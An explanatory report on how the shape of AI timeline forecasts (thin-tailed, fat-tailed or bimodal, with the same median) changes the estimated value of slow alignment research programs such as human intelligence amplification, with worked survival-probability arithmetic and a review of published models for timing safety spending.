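# How the shape of AI timeline forecasts changes the estimated value of slow alignment research

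## What a slow research program's value depends on

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Much of this research has a deadline, because a method for aligning transformative AI (TAI) has to exist before TAI does. TAI is AI with civilisation-wide effects. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives examples of AI that would meet this threshold: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because events on that scale would probably disrupt any plan that had not yet produced results.

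A slow alignment research program is one that would take more than about ten years to produce a usable result. A program due to finish in 2055 will have contributed little if TAI arrives in 2030, but it may turn out to be among the most useful work anyone did if TAI arrives in 2070. Its estimated value therefore depends on the probability that TAI arrives late, which planners take from a timeline forecast.

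### Reading a timeline forecast

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which TAI, or some narrower milestone, arrives. Forecasters usually draw it as a density, f(t), whose height is the probability per year of arrival around t years from now. The chance of arrival between 2030 and 2035 is the area under the curve between those dates. Other forecasters draw a cumulative curve, whose height at each date is the probability of arrival by then. One minus the cumulative curve is the survival probability, S(t), which is the probability that TAI has not arrived within t years from now.

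Ord's main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario and is one of the best-known forecasters of early arrival. The forecast uses its own milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its probability density peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then because most of the probability falls after the peak. His median is 2030. Ord gives the forecast's probability for each US presidential term, and adding these up gives points on the cumulative and survival curves.

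| Date | Probability of arrival by then | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 72% |
| January 2033 | 63% | 37% |
| January 2037 | 76% | 24% |
| About 2051 | 90% | 10% |

The median is one point on this curve, the date at which survival crosses 50%. Ord remarks that a listener who hears "four years" will probably think of something between three and five, but Kokotajlo gives a one-in-ten chance that the wait exceeds 25 years. Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, has a median of 2038, only eight years later than Kokotajlo's, but Ord's survival probability takes about 100 years to fall to 10%, compared with about 25 for Kokotajlo's. The medians don't show this gap, though some of it arises because the two men date different milestones.

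A forecast's tail mass is the total probability of arrival after a given late date or never. It equals S at that date. If a forecaster gives 5% to "never", the survival curve levels off at 5%.

Kokotajlo's forecast is unimodal, meaning its density has one peak. A bimodal forecast has two, usually one early and one late, with little probability between them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described roughly this kind of belief in the discussion under *The Plan: 2022 Update*. He put 20–30% on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a human in every area) arriving within about five years. If the next couple of years passed without a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, he expected AGI to take a good deal longer. His median fell in that later period.

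A forecast can have a fat right tail regardless of how many peaks it has. A fat right tail means that the probability of late arrival shrinks slowly as the date moves out. If the chance of arrival in the next year, given no arrival so far, always stayed the same, the survival probability would halve at regular intervals. With a fat tail, each halving takes longer than the one before. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the survival probability takes about four years to fall to 50%, about seven more to reach 24%, and about fourteen more to reach 10%.

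### Programs that would need decades

The clearest example of a slow program is the plan to raise human intelligence biologically first, then let the resulting people work on alignment. Its most persistent advocate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, is a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of alignment research. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he left convinced that neither he nor anyone else alive was smart enough to solve the problem.

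In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen aims for many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, a level he puts at one person in a trillion. His preferred method is reprogenetics, the engineering of the genome a child is born with. Researchers would use known statistical links between genetic variants and intelligence to choose a genome, then make a cell that carries it. They would then have to bring that cell into the chemical state from which a healthy embryo can develop, which is the main unsolved problem, and wait for the child to grow up.

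Estimates of the total delay look further apart than they are because they start counting at different points. Benson-Tilsen, in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), counts at least 15 or 20 years for the children to grow up, and concedes that the method is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. A reader commenting on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* put the gap between birth and active research at 20 to 25 years. Neither figure includes the time needed to develop the technique. Another proponent's essay, *Genetic Enhancement: A Strategy for Long(ish) AGI Timelines*, allows ten years to develop the methods and bring them to scale, then about thirty until the children and their ideas have an effect, which would require AGI to arrive no earlier than 2062. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), which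 is sceptical, estimates 15 to 30 years to wide deployment and at least 20 more before the children contribute. Its total of 35 to 50 years before the alignment work proper begins is similar to the proponent's total of about 40.

Intervening on adult brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen expects that route to take decades as well unless someone funds it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Researchers can learn which genes are associated with intelligence from the existing population, but they have no comparable data on changes to adult brains. They would have to try an intervention, wait months or years for the outcome, and try again.

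Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also favour amplification. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows even the upgraded researchers "a significant number of years or decades" to work on the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares do not present amplification as a way to solve alignment within six years, and they want governments to shut down frontier AI development first. Under their plan, the research is useful only if someone first delays AI's arrival.

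Mathematical theories of agency are a less clear-cut example. An agent here is any system with something like goals and a model of the world, such as a bacterium, a market or a neural network. Researchers hope that a general theory of such systems would show how to build an AI with the right goals. In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth proposed to clear up the basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that correctly learns human values. He expected a workable paradigm, with agreed questions and tools, within about five years. He gave the whole plan better than even odds of working in time, with a median estimate of 10–15 years until AGI. A year later he reported that the theory had progressed faster than he expected and the move into practice somewhat slower. Paradigm changes in older sciences have often taken decades, so the program could easily take longer than he hoped.

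Hiring more people may not shorten slow alignment research much. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares argues that alignment may need a good deal of serial labour, meaning thinking in which each step depends on the one before, and he compares it with the development of general relativity. A completed program could also fail. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, he and Yudkowsky suggest that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough to align a superintelligence, while three hundred years of theory without retries would very likely end in a wrong answer. Any estimate of a completed program's value therefore has to be discounted for the chance that its answer is wrong.

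### The basic formula

Suppose a program needs R years, and let v be the good it does if it finishes before TAI, already discounted for the chance that the finished result is wrong. If TAI comes first, the program pays nothing. It therefore pays v with probability S(R), and its expected value is

value = v × S(R).

Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so S(5) is 0.8 and the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If we treat Kokotajlo's milestone as the deadline, a program that needed 25 years would keep about 10% of its value on his forecast.

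Usually nobody knows R. If the possible durations are r₁, r₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, each duration contributes its own survival probability, weighted by how likely that duration is:

value = v × [p₁S(r₁) + p₂S(r₂) + …].

A slow program would be worth 100 units if it finished in time, and a forecast gives S(20) = 0.30, S(30) = 0.20 and S(40) = 0.14. If the program is certain to need 30 years, its expected value is 20 units. If it is equally likely to need 20 or 40 years, its expected value is half of 30 plus half of 14, or 22 units. The average duration is the same, but the survival curve flattens over time, so finishing a decade early gains more than finishing a decade late loses. A quick project that needs five years, with S(5) = 0.70, has an expected value of 20 units if its value on success, v, is about 29. To match it, the program that is certain to need 30 years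 must be worth about three and a half times as much when it succeeds.

Only the survival probabilities at the possible completion dates enter this sum. A forecaster could move a large block of probability from year 3 to year 12, shifting the median by years, and the slow program would still be worth 22 units.

Funding more often brings a program's completion date forward, say from year 50 to year 40, than determines whether the program exists. The gain is v × [S(40) − S(50)], which is v times the probability that TAI arrives between those two dates. For a small speed-up of n years, the gain is about v × n × f(R), so the density around the completion date matters as well as the mass beyond it. The *FAQ* works through an example with a constant yearly chance of AGI. At 5% a year, the median is just under 14 years, S(40) is about 13% and S(50) about 8%, so finishing a decade sooner lowers existential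 risk by about five percentage points. At 10% a year, the median drops below seven years and the gain to about one point. Both figures assume that AGI means ruin unless the program finishes first, and that finishing it averts the ruin, so the gains are smaller if either assumption is uncertain.

Benson-Tilsen also observes that if only one long-term program can save the situation, finishing it a year sooner is as valuable as extending a pause in AI development by a year. This follows from the formula. A one-year delay to TAI moves the whole survival curve one year to the right, so a program that needs R years has a probability of S(R − 1) on the original curve of finishing before TAI, the same as if it had needed one year less without the delay.

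This analysis assumes, for simplicity, that the speed of the research is independent of the date of TAI and that the payoff is all or nothing. In *The benefit of intervening sooner*, Benson-Tilsen models a program as a series of stages and states the first assumption explicitly. If speed and date are linked, for instance because the AI progress that brings TAI closer also speeds up the research, each S(r) is replaced by the probability that TAI has not arrived by year r given that the program takes r years. If partial progress has value, as Wentworth expects of his own work, the fixed v is replaced by a payoff that grows with the years worked before TAI, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

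For the biological programs, the relevant durations are about 20 to 50 years, well beyond most of the medians people quote. Those medians are also unstable. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski admits that his own median for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with Benson-Tilsen and single-digit years away after he talks with Kokotajlo. A slow program's value depends on the features of a forecast that determine S at 20, 30 or 40 years, which people discuss much less than the median.

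## What changes when forecasts share a median but not a shape

Two planners who both see a 50% chance of TAI within ten years can still disagree more than tenfold about the value of a 30-year program, because forecasts with the same median can have different shapes.

### Three forecasts with a ten-year median

The lognormal distribution can supply a thin-tailed forecast, a fat-tailed one and, with a little assembly, a bimodal one. In a lognormal forecast the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Two numbers fix it, the median m and the spread σ, and its survival probability is

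S(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) ÷ σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The thin-tailed forecast has σ = 0.5, so about two-thirds of its probability falls between 6 and 16.5 years from now. The fat-tailed forecast has σ = 1.2, which stretches the same two-thirds over the range from 3 to 33 years.

The bimodal forecast is a weighted average of two lognormals. The early one has a median of 4 years, a σ of 0.4 and a weight of 0.505, and the late one has a median of 30 years, a σ of 0.3 and a weight of 0.495. The weights differ slightly because about 1% of the early curve falls after year 10, and with equal weights the overall median would be later than year 12.

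These forecasts are illustrations that nobody has stated as a belief, and the figures computed from them here are original arithmetic, not published results.

| Forecast | 80% interval (years) | S(5) | S(20) | S(30) | S(50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-tailed | 5 to 19 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.014 | 0.0006 |
| Fat-tailed | 2 to 47 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Bimodal | 3 to 39 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

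For the 30-year column, 30 is three times the median, and ln 3 is about 1.10. With σ = 0.5, year 30 is 2.2 standard deviations above the centre of the bell curve, and only 1.4% of the curve lies beyond it. With σ = 1.2, it is 0.92 standard deviations above the centre, and 18% lies beyond it. A program that needs 30 years and would be worth 100 units if it finished in time therefore has an expected value of 1.4 units on the thin-tailed forecast, 18 on the fat-tailed one and 25 on the bimodal one.

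The fat-tailed forecast is the closest of the three to what well-known forecasters say they believe. In his Forethought essay, Ord gives his own 80% interval as 3 to 100 years, with a median of about 12. Fitting a lognormal to each half of his forecast separately gives a σ of about 1.1 below the median and 1.7 above it. For Kokotajlo's percentiles, the values are about 1.1 and 1.4. Ord also points out that the leading estimates Epoch AI collected in 2023 all had 80% intervals at least 50 years wide. The thin-tailed forecast's interval is 14 years wide. Few people would defend that forecast as their considered view, but a planner who hears "ten years" and plans for a date near that is roughly assuming it.

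The peak and the mean are no better than the median for ranking the three forecasts by how much slow programs are worth under each. The fat-tailed forecast peaks at 2.4 years, much earlier than the thin-tailed forecast's 7.8, but slow programs are worth far more under the fat-tailed one. The fat-tailed forecast also has the latest mean, about 21 years against 18 for the bimodal forecast, but a program that needs 20 or 30 years is worth more under the bimodal forecast.

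### Why the ranking depends on the program's length

All three forecasts have half their probability before year 10 and half after, and differ only in how they spread each half. Moving early probability closer to the present lowers the survival curve before year 10, while moving late probability further into the future raises it after year 10. The thin-tailed forecast concentrates both halves near the median, so it is the most favorable of the three for a five-year project and the least favorable for a program of 20 years or more.

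The bimodal forecast puts almost no probability between its two peaks, so survival is still 0.45 at year 20. It then drops quickly as the late peak passes, to 0.08 at year 40. Survival on the fat-tailed forecast falls steadily over the same period, to 0.12 at year 40. The two curves cross at about year 35. A program that needs 10 to 35 years does best on the bimodal forecast, and a longer one does best on the fat-tailed forecast. Biological programs need roughly 20 to 50 years, so changing the estimate for one from 30 years to 45 can change which of these forecasts favours it.

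The shape of a forecast can't change the value of short programs nearly as much. If a program finishes before the median, its survival probability is between 0.5 and 1, so its value can differ by at most a factor of two between forecasts with the same median. If it finishes after the median, its survival probability can be anywhere from 0.5 down to zero, and the ratio between two forecasts has no upper limit. In the table, the most and least favorable forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4 at five years, 5 at twenty years, 18 at thirty and 140 at fifty.

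Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a broad range of arrival dates as plausible, including dates before 2030, and concludes that frontier developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place if AI came soon. For a component of such an approach that takes three years to build, S is 0.99 on the thin-tailed forecast, 0.84 on the fat-tailed one and 0.88 on the bimodal one. For a project this short, the builders could set most of their priorities without discussing the shape of the forecast.

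The shape of a forecast can also matter when planners divide the future into periods. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) splits arrival into "soon" (within 20 years) and "later" (20 to 70 years from now). He values work on each scenario as its probability times the chance that a little more work solves the safety problem in it. With a ten-year median, "soon" is 11 times as probable as "later" on the thin-tailed forecast, about 3 times on the fat-tailed one and only 1.2 times on the bimodal one. Two funders who use his method and the same median could therefore differ ninefold in the weight they give late scenarios relative to early ones.

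Cotton-Barratt calls his cut-off somewhat arbitrary and invites readers to move it. The effect of moving it also depends on the forecast's shape. Moving the cut-off from 20 years to 10 reduces the thin-tailed ratio from 11 to 1, but the bimodal ratio only from 1.2 to 1, because the bimodal forecast puts so little probability between the two cut-offs. A bimodal forecast therefore gives planners a natural place to divide early scenarios from late ones, which a forecast with a single broad peak does not.

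### Having a program and finishing it sooner

So far the question has been whether to have a program at all, which depends on its existence value, v × S(R). Finishing the program n years sooner adds an acceleration value of v × [S(R − n) − S(R)], or about v × n × f(R). Existence value depends on all the probability after the completion date, while acceleration value depends only on the probability just before it.

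The contrast is sharpest at the median, year 10. A program due then has an existence value of half of v on all three forecasts, but finishing it a year sooner raises its chance of being in time by about 8 percentage points on the thin-tailed forecast, 3.5 on the fat-tailed one and half a point on the bimodal one. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, from finishing five years sooner at various dates.

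| Completion brought forward | Thin-tailed | Fat-tailed | Bimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From year 15 to year 10 | 29.1 | 13.2 | 1.0 |
| From year 20 to year 15 | 12.6 | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| From year 30 to year 25 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| From year 40 to year 35 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| From year 50 to year 45 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

On the bimodal forecast, a program due in year 15 has a 49% chance of finishing before TAI, and finishing five years sooner raises that by only one percentage point. The gain is small because year 10 is already too late if TAI arrives in the early peak, and year 15 is soon enough if it arrives in the late peak. On the thin-tailed forecast, the same program has only a 21% chance, but finishing five years sooner more than doubles it.

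This affects how researchers should spend their time as well as how funders should spend money. Suppose a team due to finish in year 12 considers taking two more years to check its result. On the thin-tailed forecast, the delay cuts the chance of finishing in time from 36% to 25%, so checking is worthwhile only if it raises the value of the finished result by more than 40%. The required increase is about 13% on the fat-tailed forecast and less than 1% on the bimodal forecast.

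That last figure depends heavily on knowing where the gap is. A forecaster who believes in two peaks but isn't sure whether the late one will come in 15 years or 40 should average over those possibilities, which makes the gap much shallower. The advice to take one's time between the peaks therefore depends on how confident the forecaster is in the dates of both.

Benson-Tilsen's *The benefit of intervening sooner* gives the general formula for acceleration when the program's length is uncertain. For every possible length t, take the probability that the program needs t years, multiply it by the probability that AGI arrives between the two dates on which the program would finish under the earlier and later starts, and add up the results:

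gain = ∫ p(t) × [S(t + s₁) − S(t + s₂)] dt,

where p(t) is the density of the program's length and s₁ and s₂ are the earlier and later starting times. He first tries it on a deliberately implausible forecast that gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in each of the next 100 years. Starting five years sooner then gains about five points, provided the program would finish within the century, and it gains the same five points whether the program is due in year 20 or year 80. The existence values at those two dates are very different, 80% and 20%. A flat density makes speed equally valuable at every date even as the value of the program itself declines.

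His more realistic example is a plan to amplify human intelligence and then have the amplified people solve alignment. Nothing useful happens for 20 years after the amplification method exists, and then the researchers must pass through ten stages in sequence, each taking two years on average. With a constant 5% yearly chance of AGI, having the method ready in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk of ruin by 2.3 percentage points. If we keep his program and replace his forecast, the gain is about 0.1 points on the thin-tailed forecast, 1.6 on the fat-tailed one and 2.7 on the bimodal one. His figure is therefore close to what two of the three shapes would give, but it would mislead someone with the thin-tailed forecast by a factor of more than twenty. (All of these gains assume, as he does, that AGI is certain to be ruinous unless the program succeeds first.)

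How much a program gains by finishing sooner depends on the forecast's probability density around the program's own completion date. Benson-Tilsen's rule of thumb, that hurrying matters less if the chances of AGI are very spread out through time, is right near the median, where going from year 15 to year 10 gains less on the fat-tailed forecast than on the thin-tailed one. It is wrong for a program due in year 30 or later, because only the fat-tailed forecast puts appreciable probability that late.

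### What quiet years teach

A forecast changes as time passes without TAI. Every year that goes by rules out arrival in that year, and the remaining probability has to be scaled up so that it adds to one again. If TAI hasn't arrived by year 8, the probability that it will not have arrived by year 30 becomes

S(30 | none by year 8) = S(30) ÷ S(8).

| | Thin-tailed | Fat-tailed | Bimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
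| Probability of no TAI by year 8 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| S(30), judged today | 0.014 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| S(30), judged in year 8 if no TAI | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Median remaining wait, judged in year 8 | 4 years | 12 years | 22 years |
| Chance of arrival in the next five years, judged today | 8% | 28% | 36% |
| The same chance, judged in year 8 | 55% | 28% | 4% |

After eight years without TAI, the three forecasters disagree widely, although they started with the same median and have seen the same evidence. The thin-tailed forecaster now thinks TAI is imminent. The fat-tailed forecaster thinks TAI is about as likely in the next five years as before, but has a longer median wait. The bimodal forecaster, who initially gave the highest probability of TAI within five years, now gives the lowest. The estimated value of a 30-year program that was already under way barely rises in absolute terms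 under the thin-tailed forecast and nearly doubles under the bimodal one.

In the bimodal forecast, eight years without arrival shift most of the weight from the early peak to the late one. The early peak starts with a weight of 50.5%, but only about 4% of its probability lies beyond year 8. Its weight therefore falls to about 4% by then, leaving something close to a plain forecast of arrival around year 30. Later sections cover the reasons for expecting an early peak.

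A milder version of the same process can produce a fat tail. The hazard is the chance of arrival in the next year, given no arrival so far. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the hazard is constant but gives even odds to its being 20% or 2% a year. Her overall hazard starts at 11%. After eight years without arrival, she gives the faster rate only about a 16% chance, and her overall hazard has fallen to 5%. It falls because she has learned that the slower rate is probably the true one, even though the true rate has stayed the same.

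The same effect appears whenever statisticians pool groups that differ. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which discusses the risk that an AI agent fails during a task, notes that a curve fitted across many tasks can't distinguish a hazard that declines within each task from a mixture of tasks with different hazards. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* describes a similar effect in animal lifespans, where unmeasured differences between individuals progressively slow the rise of the group's hazard. Even genetically identical animals in controlled laboratories fall into groups that age differently. Uncertainty about the pace of progress is therefore enough to give a timeline forecast a declining hazard, even if the forecaster doesn't expect progress to stall.

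People find updates of this kind hard to judge. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) shows why, using a problem in which each failed search makes eventual success less likely but success on the next try more likely. A letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is there, each drawer is equally likely to hold it. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both chances are 33%.

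A timeline forecast with 20% on "never" and the rest spread evenly over eight periods would behave the same way. After seven quiet periods, "never" would have risen from 20% to 67%, which would be excellent news for any slow program, even though the danger in the next period would be greater than ever before. But Falk and colleagues' result depends on the drawers being equally likely. The bimodal forecast puts much of its probability in the early periods and very little in the next several, so the short-run danger falls at first.

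*Predictable updating about AI risk* points out that nobody can coherently assign more than a 50% chance to one of their credences later doubling. A similar limit applies to updates from quiet years. Eight quiet years would multiply S(30) by 1 ÷ S(8), but the chance of seeing them is S(8), so the expected value of S(30) stays the same. On the bimodal forecast, S(30) has a 0.52 probability of being multiplied by 1.94 and otherwise drops to zero, which averages out to its current value.

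Waiting eight years and starting the slow program only if TAI hasn't come improves the program's prospects only on the fat-tailed forecast. A 30-year program begun in year 8 finishes in year 38. If TAI hasn't come by year 8, the program's chance of being in time on that forecast is 23%, compared with 18% for a program begun today. On the thin-tailed forecast, the chance falls from 1.4% to 0.6%. On the bimodal forecast, it falls from 25% to 21% because the late peak is eight years closer.

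Judged from today, waiting looks even worse, because TAI may arrive during the wait. Waiting succeeds with probability S(38), which is 11% on the bimodal forecast and 13% on the fat-tailed one, compared with 25% and 18% for starting now. If TAI arrives within eight years, the planner avoids spending on the program. That saving could justify waiting if the program is expensive and its early years accomplish little, but it probably doesn't for a program whose lead time begins only when children are born.

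All of this treats non-arrival as the only evidence, but forecasters would also learn from other developments. If AI systems improved quickly for eight years, a forecaster with the bimodal forecast might reasonably keep much more than 4% on the early scenario and move its peak a few years later.

### When the program's own length is uncertain

Uncertainty about how long a program will take can hide the differences between forecasts. Suppose the program's length is itself lognormal, with a median of 30 years and a spread σ_R, and is independent of when TAI comes. For a lognormal forecast with a ten-year median, the probability that the program finishes first then has a simple form:

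P(in time) = 1 − Φ(ln(30/10) ÷ √(σ² + σ_R²)).

The two spreads combine, so the answer is no longer narrow even when the forecast is. For the bimodal forecast, the same formula applies to each of the two curves, with 10 replaced by 4 in one and 30 in the other, and the final answer is the weighted average of the two results.

| Program length (80% interval) | Thin-tailed | Fat-tailed | Bimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
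| Exactly 30 years | 0.014 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 16 to 57 years (σ_R = 0.5) | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 to 108 years (σ_R = 1) | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The gap between the best and worst forecasts shrinks from a factor of 18 to a factor of 4, and then to 1.6. Almost all of the change comes from the thin-tailed column, where the estimate rises because the program might finish early. In the bottom row, the one-in-seven chance that it finishes within ten years accounts for about two-thirds of its value on that forecast. A planner relying on that row is therefore mostly valuing the small chance of a short program rather than a 30-year one.

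Whether a program has a chance of finishing early depends on the research. A mathematical theory of agency could conceivably be worked out in a decade, and Wentworth hoped his program would produce a workable paradigm in about five years, so a wide spread of possible lengths with some weight on quick success seems fair for it. Benson-Tilsen's staged program would take at least 20 years, because children have to grow up. If we assume that the amplification method existed today and average over the program's possible lengths, the probability that it finishes in time is about 0.004 on the thin-tailed forecast, 0.13 on the fat-tailed one and 0.10 on the bimodal one. If it took exactly 40 years, its average length, the probabilities would be 0.003, 0.12 and 0.08. Uncertainty about the remaining stages barely narrows the gap between the forecasts, because the 20-year minimum rules out quick success.

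Funders can safely ignore shape in a few other situations. If two programs would finish at the same time, S(R) multiplies both of their values and cancels out, so a funder choosing between two 30-year programs only needs to compare what each would achieve and how likely each is to be right. Shape also doesn't matter if one option's payoff is so large or small that no plausible shape would change the decision. To break even with a five-year project, a 30-year program must be worth S(5) ÷ S(30) times as much if it succeeds, which is 2.6 times on the bimodal forecast, 4 times on the fat-tailed one and 66 times on the thin-tailed one. The 30-year program therefore loses on all three forecasts if it is worth only twice as much, and wins on all three if it is worth a hundred times as much.

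If the payoff ratio is ten, for example, the choice depends on whether the thin-tailed forecast is credible, and the difference between a fat tail and a second peak hardly matters. That difference matters much more at 50 years, where the break-even ratio is about 8 on the fat-tailed forecast, 29 on the bimodal one and over 1,400 on the thin-tailed one.

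## Published models that set research against an uncertain deadline

Few people have published models of safety research that treat AGI's arrival date as uncertain. One estimates the value of a single slow program. The others calculate how fast a funder should spend a whole budget, and the best rate depends much less on the chance that AGI arrives late than the slow program's value does.

### A staged program against a constant yearly risk

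*The benefit of intervening sooner* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, 5% in the main case and 3% in a slower one. The research program is his staged plan for amplified researchers, with 20 years of preparation followed by ten stages of about two years each. It has a 93% chance of finishing within 50 years, which he admits is arguably optimistic.

He reports only what an earlier start would gain, but the chance of finishing in time is easy to derive. At 5% a year, the chance of getting through the 20 years of preparation without AGI is 0.95²⁰, or 0.358. Each stage finishes at a rate of 0.5 a year, and a 5% yearly chance of AGI is equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.0513. A stage therefore beats AGI with probability 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0513), or 0.907, and the program has to win that race ten times in a row:

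P(in time) = 0.95²⁰ × 0.907¹⁰ ≈ 0.358 × 0.377 ≈ 0.135.

The same calculation at 3% a year gives about 0.30. Both calculations assume the amplification method exists today. At 5% a year, each year of delay multiplies the chance by 0.95, so having the method in 10 years instead of 20 raises the chance by 0.135 × (0.95¹⁰ − 0.95²⁰), or about 0.032.

A constant 5% chance per year gives a median of 13.5 years. The middle column below replaces that constant chance with a lognormal forecast that has the same median and a σ of 1.2. Benson-Tilsen published the gains in the first column and the 0.031 in the last. The other figures are this report's own calculations.

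| | Constant 5% | Lognormal, same median | Constant 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S(10) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| S(20) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| S(40) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| S(60) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Program in time, starting now | 0.135 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Gain from starting in 5 years, not 10 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.037 |
| Gain from starting in 5 years, not 15 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| Gain from starting in 10 years, not 15 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
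| Gain from starting in 10 years, not 20 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.058 |

The first two forecasts are almost identical for 20 years, so it would be hard to tell which one someone held from their statements about that period. Yet the program's chance of finishing in time is about 40% higher under the lognormal. The gains from starting sooner barely change, and most are slightly smaller, because they depend on the probability density around the completion date rather than on the whole tail. Benson-Tilsen's rule of thumb, that starting n years sooner lowers the risk of ruin by about n/2 or n/3 percentage points, holds under both forecasts.

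Lowering the yearly chance from 5% to 3% matters more than changing the curve. It moves the median from 13.5 to about 23 years and more than doubles the program's chance of finishing in time. Changing the curve has a modest effect here partly because a constant yearly chance already leaves a fair amount of probability beyond 40 years.

### Spending a fund before an unknown date

Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, modeled a philanthropist with a fixed fund in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021). In his model, making AGI safe takes an unknown amount of research, and everyone dies if the philanthropist has not funded enough of it by the time AGI arrives. Each decade, the philanthropist decides how much to spend, and the rest earns a return. Any money left after AGI arrives safely also has some value.

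| Median wait for AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | Rising to a peak of 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The spending rates are low because the philanthropist also wants money left over. In an earlier draft, where leftover money had no value, Dickens found much higher rates, and under some conditions the best plan was to spend the entire fund at a certain point. In both versions, the best spending rate was higher when the median timeline was shorter.

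Dickens used a lognormal forecast because it leaves a real chance that the median is wrong by a factor of ten. In his example, the median is 30 years and there is a 5% chance that AGI takes more than 300. An exponential curve (a constant yearly chance) with the same median gives only about a 0.1% chance of taking that long. A Pareto curve, whose density falls as a power of the waiting time, would have an even fatter tail than the lognormal. Dickens notes that the lognormal drops off quickly by comparison, and that his example implies 99.995% confidence in AGI by the year 5000 (the correct figure is nearer 99.95%). He calls this "extremely confident", so he seems to have regarded the quick drop-off as a drawback as much as a reason to prefer the lognormal.

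In response to a reader's question, Dickens also modelled people, rather than money, as the scarce resource. He assumed that the field has 1% of the labour it needs, that recruiting and training return 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI is 2050. The best plan was to spend three decades only recruiting and training, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research until 2080. Under this plan, the field does no research in the half of cases where AGI arrives by 2050. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly, but the result shows how a high return on waiting can favour late scenarios even with an ordinary forecast.

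### Research and influence as a control problem

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. They treat spending as a control problem, which means they look for the best way to vary it over time. A single funder holds stocks of money, research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as it becomes less relevant, while influence has a half-life of under three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

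Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra work does little at very low levels, a lot in the middle and little again near the top. The funder looks for the spending path that makes this total as large as possible:

U = ∫ Q(t) × f(t) × e^(−dt) dt.

Here Q(t) is the chance of success if AGI arrives in year t, and f(t) is the forecast's density. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, accounts for other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless.

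The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The figure in brackets is the improvement in U over spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence indefinitely. If AGI arrived immediately, it would have a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
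|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

When safety is hard, the best spending rate is the highest in the table for a 2030 median and the lowest for a 2050 median. With little time, the funder has to spend quickly or not at all, but with more time it should save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve. The rates are approximate. For the hard case with a 2050 median, Cook and Corlouer give 6.5% in one passage and about 5% in another. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year, and their main practical conclusion is that funders should spend at least 5%.

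The three forecasts differ in shape as well as median. The model fits a lognormal to two points that the user supplies. For the three columns, these points were 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2030; 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060; and 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2075. Counting from 2022, they imply σ values of about 0.7, 1.1 and 0.95. The 2030 forecast therefore has both an earlier median and a much thinner tail than the other two, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

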